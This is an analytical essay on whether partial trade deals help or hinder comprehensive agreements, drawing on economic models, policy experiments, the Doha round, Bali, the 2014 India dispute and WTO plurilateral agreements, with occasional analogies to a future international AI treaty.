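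Other economists have argued that partial trade deals weaken support for wider ones. Levy (1997), in *A Political-Economic Analysis of Free-Trade Agreements*, argues that this can happen when a two-country deal gives unusually large gains to the people whose support a government needs. Suppose one group of voters decides the outcome, and it would gain 1 from worldwide free trade and 3 from a deal with one neighbor. It would approve either deal if offered alone. But once it has the neighbor deal, it would lose 2 by moving to worldwide free trade, so it votes no. Levy finds that deals between countries with similar endowments of labor, capital and other resources are most likely to have this effect.

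Levy also concludes that two-country deals can never increase political support for worldwide free trade. In the example, suppose the decisive group opposes worldwide free trade because it would lose 1 from it. The group will approve a neighbor deal only if it gains from that deal, and it then has even more to lose from going further. This reasoning is sound as long as the first deal does not change which group is decisive or what worldwide free trade is worth to that group. Baldwin's argument and the models of gradual tariff cuts describe ways that deals change those things, so "never" is too strong a claim about real politics. In some other models, a government under strong domestic political pressure joins worldwide talks because it has the option of a partial deal, while governments with similar political preferences use the same option to avoid those talks.

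Producers can also turn against a wider deal. Krishna (1998), in *Regionalism and Multilateralism*, assumes that concentrated interest groups determine trade policy, and finds that they are most likely to support partial deals that divert trade. Trade diversion occurs when a tariff preference lets a partner country's firms win customers from cheaper firms elsewhere. Suppose an outside firm can deliver a machine for 10 and a partner's firm can deliver one for 11, and both pay a tariff of 3. Buyers choose the outside firm's machine at 13 over the partner's at 14. If the tariff is removed only for the partner, its firm wins the sale at 11. Worldwide free trade would then bring the outside firm's price down to 10, and the partner's firm would lose the customers it had just gained, so it has good reason to lobby against a wider agreement. Krishna shows that a partial deal can in this way make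 worldwide liberalization politically infeasible even if it was feasible before.

Both mechanisms can operate at once. The machine maker inside the deal wants it to go no further, while the one outside lobbies to get in. Theory alone is not enough to determine which one governments listen to, but regressions on preferential tariffs offer some evidence.

The political scientists Vinod Aggarwal and John Ravenhill made a similar argument about trade deals that cover one industry at a time. In *Undermining the WTO*, written for the East-West Center, they criticized the Information Technology Agreement and the agreements on telecommunications and financial services, which many American trade analysts cited as successes. They argued that the deals had reduced political support for talks covering many sectors because they liberalized only highly competitive industries. Firms in those industries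 had been natural supporters of a full round of talks, but they no longer needed one. The East-West Center quoted Aggarwal's warning that such deals were "undermining the coalition in support of free trade."

Aggarwal and Ravenhill also noticed that special deals for protectionist industries often had the opposite effect, because buying off small but powerful opponents cleared the way for comprehensive negotiations. Suppose three industries would gain 5, 4 and 3 from a full round, two others would lose 6 and 5, and each lobbies in proportion to its stake. Supporters outweigh opponents by 12 to 11. If the industry that would gain 5 gets its own deal first, support falls to 7 and the round fails. If the government instead satisfies the industry that would lose 6, opposition falls to 5 and the round passes easily.

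A first deal's effect on domestic support depends largely on whom it satisfies. In trade, exporters who already have their market access don't help fight for the rest of an agreement, which is the domestic version of the leverage problem. For AI, a first deal that met the demands of the groups most worried about safety could weaken the campaign for binding rules, while one that reassured a military or an AI industry opposed to such rules might strengthen it.

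### Experiments on satisfied demand

Voters who want action on a problem may, like the satisfied exporters, stop asking for a stronger measure once they see a modest one. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether companies can produce this effect on purpose. In experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials, relatively modest voluntary environmental programs by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek tougher government regulation.

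The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. If the same is true of treaties, an agreement that includes everyone but requires little may satisfy more demand than a strict one with few members, because it looks more like a solution. The finding is also directly relevant to AI companies' voluntary safety commitments. Even activists became less demanding, though they might be expected to recognize a weak program and warn others.

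Voluntary action can have real benefits. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a model of companies, activists and regulators, finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. Whether the savings justify the delays depends on how much harm occurs in the meantime, a serious concern for a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

Behavioral scientists in the United States ran six experiments on a closer parallel to partial agreements, in which a weak public policy competes with a strong one. The strong policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton, and the weak one was a "nudge" that would enroll households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. Participants imagined themselves as policymakers. Some could choose only whether to introduce the tax, while others could introduce the tax, the nudge, both or neither.

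Support for the tax usually fell when the nudge was available. In later experiments, the researchers asked about both policies in varying order, and support for the tax was lower when people decided on the nudge first. The same thing happened with retirement policy, where the strong measure was a larger social security tax and the weak one was automatic enrollment in a savings plan.

| Participants | Strong policy | Support when offered alone or first | Support when the nudge was available or came first |
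|---|---|---|---|
| 201 recruited online | Carbon tax | 70% | 55% |
| 800 recruited online | Carbon tax | 72% | 63% |
| (same experiment) | Carbon tax, costs stressed | 46% | 38% |
| 802 recruited online | Carbon tax, costs stressed | 45% | 26% |
| (same experiment) | Carbon tax, with an unrelated retirement nudge | 44% | 44% |
| 1,208 recruited online | Carbon tax | 61% | 43% |
| (same experiment) | Social security tax | 59% | 41% |
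| 641 alumni of a public policy school | Carbon tax | 76% | 59% |
| (same experiment) | Social security tax | 64% | 54% |

Some of the smaller drops, including both in the 800-person experiment, were not statistically significant by the usual standard. The average effect across all the environmental comparisons was 0.30 standard deviations, which is modest but could decide a close vote. In the 1,208-person experiment, the drop turned a majority for the carbon tax into a minority.

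The unrelated retirement nudge did not change support for the carbon tax, so participants were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. The effect also ran in only one direction, since deciding on the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge, which stayed at about 86% in the environmental part of the 1,208-person experiment. Support for the carbon tax fell by 17 points even among policy school alumni, more than half of whom said they had held a position in which they influenced public policy.

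The last experiment, with 757 participants, tested two ways to remove the effect. Support for the tax was 70% when people decided on it first and 60% when they decided on the nudge first. It was 72% in a third group, which also decided on the nudge first but learned that the nudge's total effect would be small and that most emissions came from other sources. It was 73% in a fourth group, which learned that the government could use the tax revenue to cut other taxes. Neither message reduced support for the nudge.

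Being honest about how little a first measure does therefore seems to preserve demand for a stronger one without hurting the first. But governments that have just signed an agreement usually want to present it as an achievement. Campaigners and opposition parties could point out its gaps, though the results from Malhotra and colleagues suggest that some campaigners may also lose interest.

These experiments measured immediate answers to hypothetical questions about domestic policy. Negotiations on a follow-up treaty take years, during which voters may forget the first deal or discover that it did not work. Public opinion may also have less influence on a security agreement between great powers than on a tax. The experiments show that weak measures can satisfy demand for strong ones, but the effect could be much larger or smaller for an AI treaty.

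### Telling momentum from satisfied demand

A first deal can increase trust between governments but reduce demand at home for a comprehensive accord, and the two effects can cancel out. Suppose that the accord needs both willing negotiators and domestic support, and that the chances of these are independent, at 30% and 50%. The accord then has a 15% chance. If a first deal raises the chance of willing negotiators to 50% but lowers the chance of domestic support to 30%, the accord's chance is still 15%. One obstacle has shrunk and the other has grown, but neither change would show up in a count of treaties.

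The behavior of the groups that gained from the first deal offers more direct evidence. If the deal created momentum, they should keep spending money and time on the next one. If it satisfied them, they should turn to other causes, and if Levy or Krishna is right, they may start to lobby against a wider agreement. If Baldwin's mechanism is at work, companies in excluded countries would press their governments to join. Researchers can use lobbying disclosures, campaign budgets and submissions to legislatures to tell which of these is happening, if they also have figures from before the deal.

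The timing of later commitments can help show whether a small deal built trust between governments. If it did, larger commitments should follow evidence of compliance, such as a successful inspection or a prompt warning about an embarrassing accident. If they follow a summit or a change of government instead, improved relations probably produced both deals. Compliance is also stronger evidence of good faith when a government had a tempting chance to cheat, so one disclosure that hurts the government making it is better evidence than ten years of compliance with a rule that nobody wanted to break.

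Falling public support is harder to interpret, because people lose interest in problems for many reasons. The carbon tax experiments suggest two ways to check whether support fell because the first deal satisfied people's demand for action. If it did, support should fall for stronger action on the same subject but not on others, so a drop in support for all international agreements would have some other cause. Support should also recover when people learn how little the first deal covers. Researchers could apply both checks in a survey on AI by telling one random group of respondents about the US–China incident channel, telling a second group about the channel and what it omits, and telling a third nothing. They would then ask all three groups whether they support binding limits on frontier AI and whether they support an unrelated treaty.

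## The Doha round and the deals taken out of it

Trade talks offer a much longer record than AI diplomacy for testing these arguments. In one clear case, governments used early results as leverage in December 1988, when ministers met in Montreal to review the Uruguay Round at its midpoint. The round was held under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which was both a treaty and the organisation that preceded the WTO. According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), ministers had approved 11 items when the United States and the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, reached an impasse over farm subsidies. The United States wanted a commitment to eliminate them, and the EEC refused.

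The two powers accepted that they would not agree on agriculture and proposed to move ahead on other subjects, especially intellectual property, where they had a common position. *Montreal Mid-Term Review Meeting Ends in Failure* (Raghavan, 1988) reports that Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay refused, saying they would block consensus on every other subject except tropical products. To avoid an open collapse, ministers put the Montreal results on hold until April 1989. GATT's director-general would first consult governments on agriculture and three other unsettled subjects, and members would then review the whole package together. They eventually adopted a set of decisions, which appear in GATT's *Decisions Adopted at the Mid-Term Review of the Uruguay Round* (1989).

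The five governments could do this because nothing from Montreal had taken effect. A British minister told Parliament that members had agreed only provisionally on frameworks for services, tariffs and dispute settlement (Hansard, 1988). They had recorded their progress but conceded nothing, so each could still withhold its consent. The delay was also short relative to the round, which lasted eight years. Participants expected to lose at least six months.

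Raghavan, who was watching the talks, thought the review had been a mistake from the start. He made the leverage argument that no government would make a serious concession halfway through a negotiation if it might have to make another at the end. The 11 approved items suggest that this is too strong, but they were provisional, and governments might have refused to put them into force so early.

### The Doha mandate and its exception

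When WTO members launched the Doha round in 2001, they wrote this kind of linkage into the mandate. The round was a single undertaking of about 20 subjects, according to the WTO's *ROUND TEXTS and related documents*. The package included agriculture negotiations that had begun in 2000, because the Uruguay Round's agriculture agreement required members to continue reforming farm trade. Members set a deadline of January 1, 2005 for almost everything.

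Paragraph 47 of the mandate contained the exception for early agreements, which members could put into force provisionally or permanently. Elsewhere in the mandate, WTO ministers mentioned the exception in connection with "implementation", meaning the difficulties developing countries had in applying the Uruguay Round rules. At first, the exception looked like a way to give poorer members some quick relief.

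The Doha condition that members take early agreements into account when judging the final balance is hard to apply. Suppose members adopt a customs agreement early and rich countries gain most from it. To correct for this at the end of the round, negotiators would have to know how much rich countries would have conceded on farm subsidies if customs had still been under negotiation, which depends on bargaining that never took place. A government that accepts an unbalanced early deal in the hope of later compensation is therefore relying on the goodwill of the others.

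Members made little use of the exception in the round's first years. In 2006, for example, they used it to provisionally apply new reporting rules for regional trade agreements, which did not expand market access.

### The breakdown of July 2008

The round missed its 2005 deadline. In July 2008, Pascal Lamy, the WTO's director-general, brought ministers from about 40 countries to Geneva to settle the main numbers for cuts in tariffs and farm support. Four days in, he gave a package of compromise figures to seven of the largest members. The United States supported it and Brazil accepted it, but India and later China opposed some of the key numbers, according to Grammling (2008), *Major setback for WTO's Doha Round*.

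The talks broke down on July 29 over the special safeguard mechanism, which would let developing countries raise tariffs temporarily when farm imports surged or prices fell. Members had agreed to have a mechanism, but disagreed about how large a surge had to be before a country could exceed the tariff ceilings it had accepted before Doha. Khor (2008), in *Trade*, reported that the United States insisted on a trigger of at least 140%. With a 140% trigger, a country that normally imported 100,000 tonnes of rice could exceed its old ceiling only once imports reached 140,000 tonnes. India wanted a lower trigger, and its commerce minister said he would not compromise the livelihoods of some 500 million small farmers.

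Lamy said afterwards that participants had agreed on 18 of 20 topics and failed on the 19th. UN News' *Collapse of Doha round of global trade talks disappointing, says Ban* (2008) also gives his estimate that they had lost more than $130 billion a year in tariff savings, $35 billion of it in agriculture, once the cuts took full effect. The economist Robert Baldwin noted in *The botched Doha Round negotiations on a Special Safeguard Mechanism* (2009) that negotiators had tentatively settled dozens of issues that looked more contentious than the safeguard, so many negotiators expected the break in talks to be short.

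If this account is right, an early harvest might have saved most of the package. But the journalist Paul Blustein interviewed participants for *The Nine-Day Misadventure of the Most Favored Nations* and concluded that the meeting had fallen far short of consensus. Powerful American farm and industrial groups and leading members of Congress were deeply dissatisfied with Lamy's compromise. American negotiators accused China of walking away from the deal, but in Blustein's view the Americans abandoned it. Cotton was the 20th topic, and ministers never got to it. Grammling reports that some observers thought the United States could not have offered the deeper cuts in cotton subsidies that the draft required, and preferred to let the talks fail on something else.

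Blustein's account also gives reason to doubt that the 18 topics were really settled. Under a single undertaking, a government risks little by accepting a text it dislikes, because it can still reject the whole package. Some members might have withdrawn their consent if Lamy had proposed putting the 18 topics into force without the rest.

### The small package of 2011

After the 2008 breakdown, members tried to agree on parts of the round without waiting for the whole. South Africa immediately said it would support such an "early harvest" for the least developed countries (LDCs). By 2011, members were considering an LDC package whose two main items were duty-free access for LDC exports and cuts in cotton subsidies. Ministers had accepted both in Hong Kong in 2005, according to Third World Network (2011), an advocacy group for developing countries. Both were still on hold in 2011 because the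 rest of the round was unfinished.

The United States, China and many others wanted additions, so Lamy proposed an "LDC-plus" package with five further items. *WTO Members debate December deliverables package* (Raja, 2011) lists them as trade facilitation (simpler customs procedures), export subsidies in agriculture, a mechanism to monitor the special treatment of developing countries, and first steps on fisheries subsidies and environmental goods. In July Lamy conceded that the package was not taking shape. The American ambassador, Michael Punke, complained that participants were happier to discuss what others could give than what they could contribute themselves (Miles, 2011, *WTO's Lamy sees paralysis in global trade talks*). Third World Network blamed the extra items, which it thought too complex to settle by December.

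Members chose to link these subjects because each government wanted something in return for its own contribution. The package was an exception to the single undertaking, and they could have passed the two LDC items alone. Their choice suggests that the single-undertaking rule was partly a result of how governments bargain, so dropping it would not necessarily make them settle issues one at a time.

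Some developing countries objected for a different reason. They feared that rich members would choose what went into an early harvest. In December 2011, the South Centre, a policy organisation for developing countries, warned in *Some Critical Issues for Developing Countries* that taking trade facilitation out early would further marginalise development issues. It advised its members to insist that those issues come first in any early harvest.

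Members later settled most of Lamy's items one by one. They agreed on trade facilitation and the monitoring mechanism in 2013 and on farm export subsidies in 2015, and reached a partial deal on fisheries subsidies in 2022.

### Bali: one deal in force, another promised

At their conference in Bali in December 2013, ministers adopted decisions on ten Doha issues. The most valuable was the Trade Facilitation Agreement, which simplifies customs procedures and speeds up clearance at ports. Unusually, it lets developing countries wait to apply a provision until they have the capacity to do so. Rich members that want them to comply sooner therefore have a reason to help pay for that capacity.

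India wanted a decision on public stockholding, in which a government buys food from farmers at a set price, stores it and distributes it cheaply to the poor. WTO rules count such purchases as a subsidy and calculate it as

support = (government price − reference price) × eligible quantity.

The reference price is fixed at the average world price in 1986–88. Most developing countries may give support of up to 10% of the value of a crop's production. *Public Stockholding for Food Security*, by Sharma, Neogi and colleagues, who favor changing the rules, compiles India's reports to the WTO on its rice program and lists a reference price of $262.51 a tonne.

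| Marketing year | Government price ($ per tonne) | Eligible quantity (million tonnes) | Calculated support ($ million) | Share of production value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 375.41 | 44.33 | 5,005 | 11.5% |
| 2019–20 | 384.00 | 52.00 | 6,318 | 13.7% |
| 2020–21 | 377.50 | 60.08 | 6,909 | 15.2% |
| 2021–22 | 390.58 | 58.94 | 7,549 | 15.2% |
| 2022–23 | 380.77 | 54.04 | 6,391 | 12.1% |
| 2023–24 | 395.52 | 51.22 | 6,812 | 12.0% |

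India exceeded the 10% limit every year, but it would have stayed under the limit in all six years if the reference price in the formula had been 17% higher, at about $307 a tonne. That is a small correction for more than thirty years of inflation. The agricultural economist Alan Matthews, in CAP Reform's *WTO failure on trade facilitation agreement puts question mark over Doha timeline*, points out that under this formula a government can appear to subsidize its farmers even while it pays them less than the current world price.

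Ministers in Bali left the formula unchanged but agreed on a "peace clause", under which members would not bring legal complaints against existing stockholding programs for staple crops. A government that relied on the clause had to report its support in detail and ensure that its stocks did not distort trade. The ministers also promised to negotiate a permanent solution by their 2017 conference.

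The two halves of the bargain had different dates. Members were to adopt the protocol, the legal text that would add the Trade Facilitation Agreement to the WTO's rules, by July 31, 2014. The agreement could take effect a year later if two thirds of members ratified it. India would have to consent more than three years before it could expect a permanent solution.

### India's refusal and the settlement

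The previous Indian government had accepted these dates. Narendra Modi's government, which took office in May 2014, did not want to wait until 2017 and demanded a solution by the end of the year, DW (2014) reported. On July 25, India's ambassador told the WTO that the Trade Facilitation Agreement had to be part of a single undertaking with the permanent solution on food security, according to Global Issues' *South Stymies North in Global Trade Talks* (2014). The July 31 deadline passed without a protocol.

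Nirmala Sitharaman, then India's commerce minister, explained the decision to parliament in the Lok Sabha's *Statement regarding India's stand in the WTO*. She said that some developed countries had worked hard on trade facilitation but shown little interest in the other Bali decisions, and that developing countries feared "other issues would be ignored" once the trade facilitation agreement was on its way into force. The South Centre had made nearly the same prediction in 2011.

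Sitharaman also said that India was already introducing similar customs reforms of its own accord, so the agreement would have required little of India. The other members probably needed India's consent more than its compliance, because under the consensus rule none of them could add the agreement to the WTO's rules without it. That consent was easy for India to give and valuable to everyone else, which made it ideal for bargaining.

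Matthews sympathized with India's complaint about the formula but thought its tactics were poor. He wrote that India had alienated governments whose support it needed and had made little effort to say what it wanted. Its group of developing countries submitted a proposal only on July 23, and it was almost the same as a 2012 proposal that others had already criticized. India also hadn't met the peace clause's reporting conditions, so its programs were still open to legal challenge. Matthews mentioned that the economist Arvind Subramanian had suggested India offer to limit its right to raise tariffs in exchange for more freedom to subsidize. India was instead only threatening to withhold something its ministers had already granted.

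The United States and India negotiated an end to the deadlock that autumn. On November 27, the WTO's General Council adopted three decisions, Raja reported. It approved the protocol and agreed to resume the rest of the work planned after Bali. According to Third World Network, it also clarified that the peace clause would last until members found a permanent solution, and moved the target date for that solution from 2017 to December 31, 2015.

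India's refusal had therefore won its existing programs protection with no end date within four months. Until then, India had reason to worry about what would happen if 2017 passed without a solution. But in return for adopting the protocol it received only a promise to try harder on the permanent solution, and the Trade Facilitation Agreement entered into force in February 2017.

### What trade facilitation was worth

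When the July deadline passed, the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Statement by Amb Froman on WTO Trade Facilitation Agreement Protocol Failure* estimated that the agreement would have generated "hundreds of billions of dollars" in economic activity. This forecast came from the office that had negotiated the agreement for the US and wanted other members to adopt it. It also cannot be compared directly with Lamy's $130 billion for the 2008 package, which measures tariff savings.

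Measuring what the agreement has added is harder. Trade costs may fall in a country after it joins, but India's reforms show that some governments would have simplified their customs procedures anyway. A simple comparison of trade before and after 2017 would include the effects of those reforms too. Developing countries also apply different provisions at different times, so the effects do not begin on a single date. Researchers can use these differences in timing to check whether trade costs fall when a country starts to apply a provision, and whether they fall more than in similar countries that have not yet applied it.

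Any judgment of India's refusal should count the true gain from the agreement, even if it was a small fraction of the American forecast. If India had held out for years, every member, including developing countries with slow ports and no stake in Indian rice, would have lost whatever the agreement was worth over that time.

### From Bali to Nairobi and after

Supporters of the 2014 settlement expected it to lead to further progress. USTR's *Statement by Ambassador Froman Welcoming WTO Decisions Regarding the Trade Facilitation Agreement* called it a win that would let members return to the WTO's core negotiations. The WTO's annual report for that year described the dispute as a test that members had passed.

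The momentum did not carry over to the rest of the round. In their Nairobi declaration of December 2015, ministers recorded that many members reaffirmed the Doha mandate and others did not. By then, according to Trade β Blog's *UPDATES* (2025), members no longer agreed on whether the round existed. They also missed the new target date for a permanent solution on stockholding and repeated their promise to find one.

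In late 2026, WTO members still had not found a permanent solution on public food stockholding. The most detailed proposal dates from 2022 and has the support of about 80 developing countries. It would replace the 1986–88 reference price with a recent average or adjust it for inflation, and would count only the food a government actually buys. It would also cover all foodstuffs and programs that began after 2013. Opponents fear that governments could build up large subsidized stocks and later release them onto world markets. At a meeting on November 23, 2026, several of the proposal's supporters again asked to negotiate on it, while at least one member said it would not support a stockholding deal outside a more comprehensive one. The WTO's *Members briefed on food export restrictions history, safeguard mechanism* (2026) reports that the chair had received no new submissions since October.

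The special safeguard over which the 2008 talks collapsed is in the same position. Its supporters want to negotiate it on its own, but some exporting countries refuse to discuss it separately from wider cuts in farm tariffs.

India and its opponents have swapped positions on whether to link stockholding to other issues. In 2014, India insisted on tying it to trade facilitation. According to Peter Ungphakorn's *Pessimism reigns as WTO members struggle to kick-start farm talks* (Trade β Blog, 2026), India now wants stockholding handled separately, under its own mandate, while the United States and others say it makes sense only as part of a general reform of farm support. This is what we would expect if the leverage argument is right, because in 2014 India could withhold something that others needed, whereas now it needs their consent.

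The interim protection may also have made a permanent solution less urgent. Sharma and colleagues report that India is the only member to have used the peace clause, which already shields its rice program indefinitely. India would gain legal certainty from a permanent solution, but it can manage without one, so it has little reason to offer lower tariffs in exchange. Countries that want to start new programs or stockpile other foods would gain more, but they have less to offer in return. India, the government with the most influence on this subject, already has part of what it demanded, like the voters in the carbon tax experiments who had already chosen a nudge.

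Negotiators don't seem to have gained much useful experience of working together, either. In autumn 2026, WTO staff were briefing them on the history of their own talks. The *UPDATES* timeline describes this as going back to school when institutional knowledge was dwindling. Models in which partners learn to trust each other depend on someone remembering earlier rounds.

### Why the round failed

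The single undertaking does not seem to have been the main obstacle to agreement, because later talks held without it also failed. The rule did make failure in 2008 more damaging, since it let a dispute about one safeguard hold up 18 other topics. But the Uruguay Round had ended in agreement under the same rule, even after the crisis in Montreal, and the small package of 2011 failed without it. Since Nairobi, members have been free to negotiate agriculture apart from the rest of the Doha agenda, yet three ministerial conferences in a row, up to March 2026, have ended with no outcome on agriculture.

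The talks on farm subsidies may even have gone worse without a large package. Governments that would lose from subsidy cuts were most likely to accept them in return for access to other countries' markets for industrial goods and services, and without a package nobody is offering them anything. Matthews similarly suggested that a permanent solution on stockholding might be easier to reach in a full Doha agreement than alone.

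Another explanation is a shift in economic power. After Montreal, a GATT diplomat told Raghavan that people had previously assumed only the United States and the EEC could block a decision. In *Have Majors and GATT Learnt Lessons of Montreal?* (1988), Raghavan wrote that Montreal was the first time in GATT's 41 years that developing countries had counted. Even so, the Montreal crisis began as a quarrel between the two largest powers. By 2008, a compromise acceptable to Washington and Brussels was no longer enough. Grammling concluded that India, China and Brazil had become powers of equal standing and that no deal was possible against their development interests.

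The change affected what each side was willing to concede as well as who could refuse a deal. In 2008, the European trade commissioner said he needed new access in practice to emerging economies' markets, not just lower legal ceilings on their tariffs. Those governments answered that this was a development round and that they should give less than rich countries. In 2011, Punke said that a deal would require meaningful contributions from "all major players." These positions were hard to reconcile in any format, which is why the large package and the small one failed in much the same way.

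Governments could also turn to bilateral and regional trade agreements. More than 400 were in force by 2008, and Blustein thought governments were increasingly tempted to see them as reasonable substitutes for a WTO agreement. An industrial exporter that had gained access to its main markets through such a deal would have less reason to lobby for Doha, as Krishna's and Levy's models imply. Farm subsidies are hard to cover in these deals, however, because a government can cut a tariff for one partner alone, but a subsidy cut benefits every competitor. Matthews argued in 2014 that none of the alternatives would produce solid rules on farm support. So countries that wanted such rules still needed the WTO, but they may have lost allies that no longer needed it.

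It is also difficult to tell whether bilateral deals hurt the Doha round or the round's troubles led to the deals. Governments signed more of them partly because they were disappointed with the WTO, and the accounts of July 2008 don't show any minister walking away because a better offer was waiting elsewhere. Those accounts most directly support the shift in power as the explanation for the failure. Other deals probably made failure easier to accept, although the single undertaking made it more damaging.

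### Whether the early deals did the damage

Early harvests did not cause the 2008 breakdown, because members had not yet taken anything of comparable value out of the round. Trade facilitation was still part of the package when ministers met in Geneva. Members turned to small deals after the large one had failed, first in 2011 and then in Bali, so the round is not a case of early harvests blocking a comprehensive agreement.

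The Bali deal could still have reduced whatever chance remained, but that chance was already small in 2013, since members were never again as close to an agreement on agriculture as they had been in 2008. When India held back the Trade Facilitation Agreement, other members improved the peace clause but did not change the subsidy formula. They might have given more if India had waited longer or offered something on tariffs. But India's consent was indispensable, and withholding it for four months did not get them to settle even this one subject, so it seems unlikely that holding back the same agreement could have secured a reform of farm trade as a whole.

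The case against Bali is stronger if we consider only stockholding. India said that members would neglect the subject once trade facilitation was in force, and they have since missed every deadline they set for a permanent solution. Some might have neglected it anyway, because they object to what the solution would allow. Still, India could have asked for both measures to take effect on the same day. Because it accepted different dates in Bali, it later had to choose between breaking its word and losing its best leverage.

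It still has some means of pressure, as do other members who want changes in farm trade. Because the WTO decides by consensus, each new proposal gives them another chance to withhold consent. In Yaoundé in March 2026, Brazil tied progress on electronic commerce, which the United States badly wanted, to progress on agriculture, according to Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026). Argentina and its neighbors had used a similar tactic with other subjects in Montreal. This time, ministers went home without an agreement on electronic commerce or agriculture.

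## Plurilateral agreements: going ahead without everyone

When WTO members cannot all agree, some can make a plurilateral agreement, which binds only those that join. Governments have made such agreements since the 1970s, and several later became rules for all members. An AI accord may also have to start with willing states and later bring in those that were unwilling at first.

### Two ways to handle free-riders

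A closed agreement gives its benefits only to its members. Under the WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement, a government lets firms from other participating countries compete for the public contracts it has listed and can turn away firms from anywhere else. Outsiders cannot free-ride, and their exporters have a reason to press their governments to join.

On most other subjects, it is harder to limit an agreement's benefits to the countries that sign it, because the most-favoured-nation rule requires WTO members to extend a tariff cut to all other members. Procurement is an exception only because the drafters of the GATT left it outside the main rules against discrimination. For other subjects, members can use Annex 4 of the WTO's founding treaty, which lists agreements that create rights and duties only for the members that accept them. But adding an agreement to Annex 4 requires a consensus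 of all members, so countries that haven't joined the agreement can stop it from becoming part of WTO law.

A critical-mass agreement gives its benefits to all WTO members, including those that offer nothing in return. The participants limit this free riding by agreeing that the deal takes effect only once they account for a large share of trade in the products concerned, often about 90%. Each participant then adds the new commitments to its own list, which does not require outsiders' consent.

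Suppose five countries account for 35%, 25%, 20%, 12% and 8% of trade in a product. With a 90% threshold, the deal fails if any of the four largest stays out, so none of them can free-ride. The smallest can, but the others lose little as a result. At 85%, either of the two smallest could stay out but not both, so each might wait for the other to join. At 95%, even the smallest is indispensable and can demand concessions for joining. Raising the threshold therefore reduces free-riding but gives more countries a veto. The same would be true of an AI pact that took effect once its members held 90% of the world's advanced computing power. Any country with more than a tenth of that power, as the United States certainly has, could block the pact by staying out.

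The two designs also differ in how likely they are to grow. A closed agreement puts pressure on outsiders to join, as in Baldwin's domino theory. A critical-mass agreement puts pressure on large countries to join before it takes effect, but afterwards a country that has stayed out gets the benefits without joining.

### How the codes of 1979 became rules for all

The Tokyo Round of trade talks, which ended in 1979, produced nine agreements, called codes, that each government could sign or decline. They covered anti-dumping duties, subsidies, customs valuation, import licensing, technical standards, government procurement, civil aircraft, dairy products and beef. Most signatories were industrial countries.

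GATT members decided that the codes would not reduce the existing rights of countries that stayed out, including their right to most-favoured-nation treatment. A country that stayed out could therefore expect many of the benefits without the obligations. However, the United States reserved one benefit for countries that had accepted the subsidies code or similar obligations. Before imposing duties to offset their subsidies, it would check whether the imports had harmed American producers. This gave some exporters a reason to want their governments to sign, but most developing countries still stayed out of most codes.

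In 1995, revised versions of five of the nine codes became binding on every WTO member. They covered anti-dumping, subsidies, customs valuation, import licensing and technical standards. The countries that had stayed out accepted them because they were part of the Uruguay Round's single undertaking, not because seeing the codes work had persuaded them. The United States and the European Community had made the package very hard to refuse.

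Until then, a country could reject a new agreement and keep its rights under the original GATT of 1947. Negotiators removed this option by creating the WTO, with its own, legally separate version of the GATT. The United States and the European Community joined the WTO and withdrew from the old treaty. They then owed most-favoured-nation treatment only to countries that had joined the WTO and accepted the whole package, including the former codes.

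Suppose that secure access to those two markets is worth 20 to a developing country. Under the package, it would gain textile exports worth 4 but lose 2 from the former codes and 3 from the new patent rules, leaving it with 19. If it could refuse and keep its old rights, it would refuse and stay at 20. Once refusing means losing its access, its choice is between 19 and nothing, so it joins even though it ends up slightly worse off than before the round.

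The codes made the later agreement easier to write and probably gave officials some experience. Negotiators carried the customs valuation code over almost unchanged, though they rewrote much of the subsidies code. But they may not have needed the codes to get everyone's consent. The Tokyo Round produced no code on intellectual property, yet rules on it became binding on all members through the same package. Access to the two largest markets probably persuaded reluctant governments to accept the package.

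### A club that stayed small and a threshold deal that grew

The other four codes remained plurilateral. Members ended the dairy and beef agreements in 1997, while the aircraft agreement continued among its signatories. The procurement agreement became much stricter. Its parties signed a broader version in 1994 and revised it again in 2012, but it covers only about 50 of the WTO's 166 members. More than half of those 50 belong to the European Union.

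Many governments like to buy from domestic firms, and the procurement agreement was never part of the package they had to accept in 1995. To join, a government must also negotiate with the existing parties and open enough of its own contracts to satisfy them. China applied in 2007, and the parties found its successive offers too small. The parties have deepened their own commitments, and their ability to exclude outsiders gives them leverage over each newcomer, but most other governments have not joined.

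The Information Technology Agreement took the critical-mass approach. In December 1996, 29 governments agreed to abolish tariffs on computers, semiconductors, telecommunications equipment and related products, as long as participants accounted for about 90% of world trade in them by April 1997. The original group's share was about 83%, but others joined in time, and the cuts began that July. Membership later passed 80, partly because countries applying to join the WTO, such as China, had to promise to sign.

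In 2015, more than 50 members agreed to abolish tariffs on a further 201 products. The earlier, partial deal had probably helped them reach this deeper one by giving negotiators a working method and electronics firms a reason to want more. But India, which had joined the first deal in 1997, refused to join the expansion. Its commerce ministry said the first deal had almost wiped out the country's IT industry. Cheaper computers presumably helped Indian software exporters, but the hardware makers' losses were easier to see. A first deal can turn a participant against a second if the losses at home are visible enough.

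Aggarwal and Ravenhill criticized the first agreement for taking supporters away from broader talks, and the same criticism applies to the 2015 expansion. But the Doha round was already close to its end by then, so the expansion probably could not have done much damage.

| Agreement | Participants | Who receives the benefits | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Round codes (1979) | Mostly industrial countries | Varied by code | Five of nine bound all members from 1995 |
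| Government procurement | About 50 WTO members | Participants only | Stricter rules, still a club |
| Information Technology Agreement (1996) | 29 at first, later more than 80 | All WTO members | More than 50 members added 201 products |
| Investment facilitation | 131 in October 2026 | Investors from outside too, for published rules and simpler procedures | Not part of WTO rules |
| Electronic commerce | 67 in October 2026 | Participants, for the duty-free promise | Interim arrangements outside WTO rules |

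### Three decisions that fell together in Yaoundé

The investment and e-commerce agreements were on the agenda when trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. The Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement would make participants publish their rules for foreign investors and simplify their procedures. Its 129 participants asked to add it to Annex 4. IISD, a research institute that follows trade negotiations, reports in *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes* that Türkiye's minister withdrew his country's objection in the opening session, which left India as the only opponent. India still refused, and its commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, said that it had shown "the courage to stand alone", according to Outlook India's *India Opposes China-Led IFD Pact’s Entry into WTO Framework*.

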